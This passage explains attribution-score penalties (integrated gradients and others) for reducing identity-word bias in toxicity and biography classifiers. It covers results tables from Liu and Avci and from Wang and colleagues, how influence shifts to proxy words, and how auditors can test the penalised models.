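$I$ is the set of identity words in the comment, $a_i$ is the IG score of word $i$ for the probability of "toxic", and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They chose $\lambda = 10^6$, which nearly rules out nonzero scores for identity words. A single score of 0.001 adds 1 to the loss, more than the 0.69 added by giving the correct label a probability of 0.5.

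The table compares four ways of training the network. The placeholder method replaces every identity word with the same special token, and the reweighting method counts comments with identity words more heavily. The last three columns come from artificial sentences such as "Hug ___" (harmless) and "I hate ___" (toxic), completed with different identity words. Liu and Avci added up the absolute differences between each identity word's false positive rate and the overall rate, and did the same for false negatives. AUC is the probability that a random toxic sentence gets a higher toxicity score than a random harmless one.

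| Training | Mean score of "gay" | Accuracy | F1 | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.272 | 0.955 | 0.728 | 2.77 | 3.51 | 0.885 |
| IG penalty | 0.000 | 0.958 | 0.752 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.952 |
| Placeholder | −0.006 | 0.939 | 0.607 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.930 |
| Reweighting | 0.353 | 0.957 | 0.739 | 2.90 | 3.06 | 0.850 |

With the penalty, the probability of toxicity became 0.141 for "I am gay" and 0.144 for "I am straight". This is good evidence that the IG scores were related to the network's behaviour, because forcing an irrelevant number to zero would not have brought the two predictions together. The reweighted network also supports this, since its score for "gay" and its false-positive gap both rose.

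The placeholder's perfect gaps are less impressive than they look. Once the same token replaces every identity word, the artificial sentences become identical, so the gaps have to be zero. The price was a much lower F1 on real comments. (Accuracy hides most of this loss, because fewer than 10% of the training comments were toxic and a classifier that flagged nothing would still be right about 90% of the time.)

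On real comments that contained identity words, the penalty had a smaller effect. False positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of these comments, and false negatives rose from 5.7% to 5.8%. Liu and Avci also concede that the network ignores an identity word even when somebody uses it as an insult, and that a person has to supply the list of words.

Training took 30 minutes with the penalty and one minute without it. The penalty adds time because IG requires gradients at many points on the line, and training must also compute how each gradient changes with the network's weights. Using 10 steps instead of 50 reduced the time to six minutes. Liu and Avci also applied the penalty to a network that had already finished ordinary training. After two more passes through the data, the gaps were 0.00 and 0.19, and F1 was slightly lower than before, at 0.720.

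### How the network changed

Training could lower a word's IG score just by moving its embedding towards the baseline. Liu and Avci prevented the penalty from changing the embeddings directly, partly because they thought this would break IG's axioms and partly because it would be slow. The embeddings still moved, since the ordinary loss continued to adjust them to the rest of the network. The nearest neighbours of "gay" were swear words in the network trained without the penalty, but its nearest neighbour in the penalised network was the padding token, so the penalised network may have learned to treat "gay" almost like a blank.

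*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) later applied the idea to a larger model, BERT. It penalised the scores of words such as "Muslim" and "black", using sampling-and-occlusion instead of IG, and tested the result on news articles that mention these groups. But a classifier can also reduce false positives by flagging less text overall. The *Reproducibility Report* (2021) on that work found that lower false positive rates on the news articles went together with poor detection of hate speech.

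*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) used IG scores as a training target in a RoBERTa model that classifies bank customers' requests. In one version, a new model learned to reproduce the IG scores of a normally trained model. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.0%, and from 70.3% to 77.9% on requests with misleading keywords. The paper warns that scores taken from an earlier model carry over that model's biases. If the earlier model relied on "she", the new one would learn to do the same.

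### Penalties for race and gender in BERT

Wang and colleagues compared penalties based on several attribution methods in their toxicity classifiers. They lowered the average score of the group words during training. They chose the strength of the penalty by balancing accuracy against fairness on validation comments, whereas Liu and Avci had used F1 alone.

The gap between groups in the share of toxic comments missed narrowed for race, gender and religion, which was the most consistent improvement. The gap in accuracy also narrowed considerably for gender, and swapping the group words changed the predictions less for race. One of the penalties on the plain gradient did particularly well for gender: it improved accuracy, narrowed both gaps and reduced the average effect of swapping group words. Penalties on attention and on gradient times input also worked well. However, Wang and colleagues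 chose a separate penalty strength for each fairness measure, so a single model may not show all the improvements.

They left IG out of most of these experiments because of the computing resources it needs. Computing the scores for one comment in BERT took 7.0 GB of memory with IG and 0.6 GB with the plain gradient, and training needs more. They tested an IG penalty only in BERT, and only for race. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for penalties on each of the two ways of combining a token's embedding scores.

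| Measure | Ordinary training | IG penalty, mean | IG penalty, norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| Gap in false negative rate | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Average effect of a swap | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

The IG penalty greatly reduced the gap in missed toxic comments but widened the other two gaps. It reduced the average swap effect by only about a fifth, while training on swapped copies of the texts had reduced it by more than four fifths. The penalty also lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because 3.34 and 3.42 each appear for two different measures, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

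In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues combined a penalty on gradient times input with swapped copies. For gender, the average swap effect was about 0.55 points with the penalty alone, 0.49 with the copies alone and 0.001 with both. They report no accuracy for the combined method, so it is unclear whether the classifier still worked well. A classifier that gave every comment the same probability would also have a swap effect of zero.

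### Auditing the treated classifiers again

Wang and colleagues then repeated their audit on BERT classifiers they had trained with penalties against race bias. For each attribution method, they again measured how well the scores on group words correlated with the effects of swaps.

IG became worse at identifying the comments that a swap would affect most, especially in classifiers trained with other gradient-based penalties. Attention scores also became much less useful, especially after training with penalties on attention. Occlusion and the norm-based scores of the simpler gradient methods still worked well, and some improved.

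Smaller swap effects in the treated classifiers may have made the comments harder to sort, but that can't be the whole explanation, since occlusion still sorted the same comments well. Another possible reason is that penalties on the plain gradient act at the text itself, while IG also uses gradients at points between the text and the baseline. If the penalty removes much of the signal at the text and leaves irrelevant gradients at the points in between, IG's scores become noisier.

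Occlusion and gradient norms held up, but they can still mislead an auditor about the size of the problem, because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. They may identify the comments most affected by swapping gender words even if all the scores have become small enough to look harmless.

### Why a low score becomes weaker evidence

In a bag-of-words classifier, the logit score of a word that occurs once is its weight $w$. The penalty on that word is then $\lambda w^2$, the usual squared penalty on weights, applied only to the words on the list. If training reduces the weight of "she" to zero, the word has no effect on the classifier's output.

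In a transformer, a word can score zero even though the output depends on it, because positive and negative gradients along the line from the baseline to the input can cancel out. In a classifier trained without a penalty on the word's score, it would be a coincidence if they cancelled out in text after text. A penalty makes this more likely, because training reduces the total loss, and gradients that cancel out lower the penalty as much as removing the word's influence would. A score of zero for "she" after such training therefore shows that the penalty lowered the score, but not that the classifier has stopped using the word.

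Liu and Avci also used their method to raise scores, setting a target of 1 for a list of toxic words. With 5% of the training data, this raised the mean score of "hell" from 0.002 to 0.673. The network also became more accurate, so the higher scores probably reflected real use of these words, although a developer had largely decided in advance what the scores would be.

Researchers have also built models whose attributions look clean while their predictions stay biased.

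### Influence that moves to other words

Even when the classifier truly stops using the listed words, it can start relying on other words associated with gender. Suppose a linear regression predicts a hiring score from biographies, half of which are women's. "She" occurs once in every woman's biography and never in a man's, and has a weight of −0.8. "Children" occurs once in 40% of the women's biographies and 10% of the men's, and has a weight of zero. A strong penalty then forces the weight of "she" to zero.

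Of the people whose biographies mention children, 80% are women, compared with 40% of the rest. "Children" can therefore partly substitute for "she" in the regression, and its best weight becomes $-0.8 \times (0.8 - 0.4) = -0.32$. The average difference between women's and men's predicted scores is then $0.32 \times (0.4 - 0.1) = 0.096$, or 12% of the original 0.8. In this kind of model, the share of the original difference that returns equals the share of the variation in gender that the remaining words can explain. Hundreds of proxy words together could therefore restore most of the difference.

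Biographies contain many words that hint at gender without stating it. In *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), a RoBERTa model predicted gender from biographies with 99% accuracy, and with 90% accuracy after explicit gender indicators were removed. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from occupation, since a classifier that recognises a nurse can guess that the person is a woman.

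Wang and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they penalised only five pronouns but measured swap effects with their full lists of gender words. If the influence had moved from "she" to "mother", swapping all the words would have revealed it. Bias fell only slightly less than when they penalised the full lists, and accuracy dropped less. However, gender already had little effect on their BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, and the test can't detect influence that moved to words outside the lists, such as "children".

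*Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (2022) trains a model to find the words in a biography that reveal gender, rather than using a fixed list, and then limits how much the occupation classifier depends on them. Adversarial training works on the predictions instead. A second model is trained to predict gender from the classifier's output, and the classifier is rewarded when those predictions are wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that this reduced their bag-of-words classifier's norm correlation to 0.41, about half its value with separate thresholds for women and men. But the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men was 14 percentage points, the largest among their bag-of-words classifiers, so less reliance on gendered language didn't produce equal treatment.

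### A check that training has not targeted

An auditor of a penalised classifier needs to test its outputs. The most direct test is to swap all the gender words in new texts, including words that were not on the penalty list, and compare how much the outputs change with how much they change for the same classifier trained without the penalty. The auditor should therefore ask the developer which words and which scores the training targeted. The auditor must also compare the two classifiers' accuracy, because a classifier that hardly responds to anything in the text would pass the swap test too.

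A developer could improve this test by randomly splitting the gender words into two halves and penalising only one. If swapping words in the unpenalised half then changes the output more than it did before the penalty, influence has moved from the penalised words to the unpenalised ones. Repeating the experiment with the other half penalised would show whether the result depends on a few particular words.

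Swaps don't cover proxy words, so the auditor also needs to compare error rates for actual women and men. If there is a gap, the norm correlation that Cheng and colleagues used, which leaves out occupation words, can help show whether the classifier relies on proxies even though every word on the penalty list scores zero.
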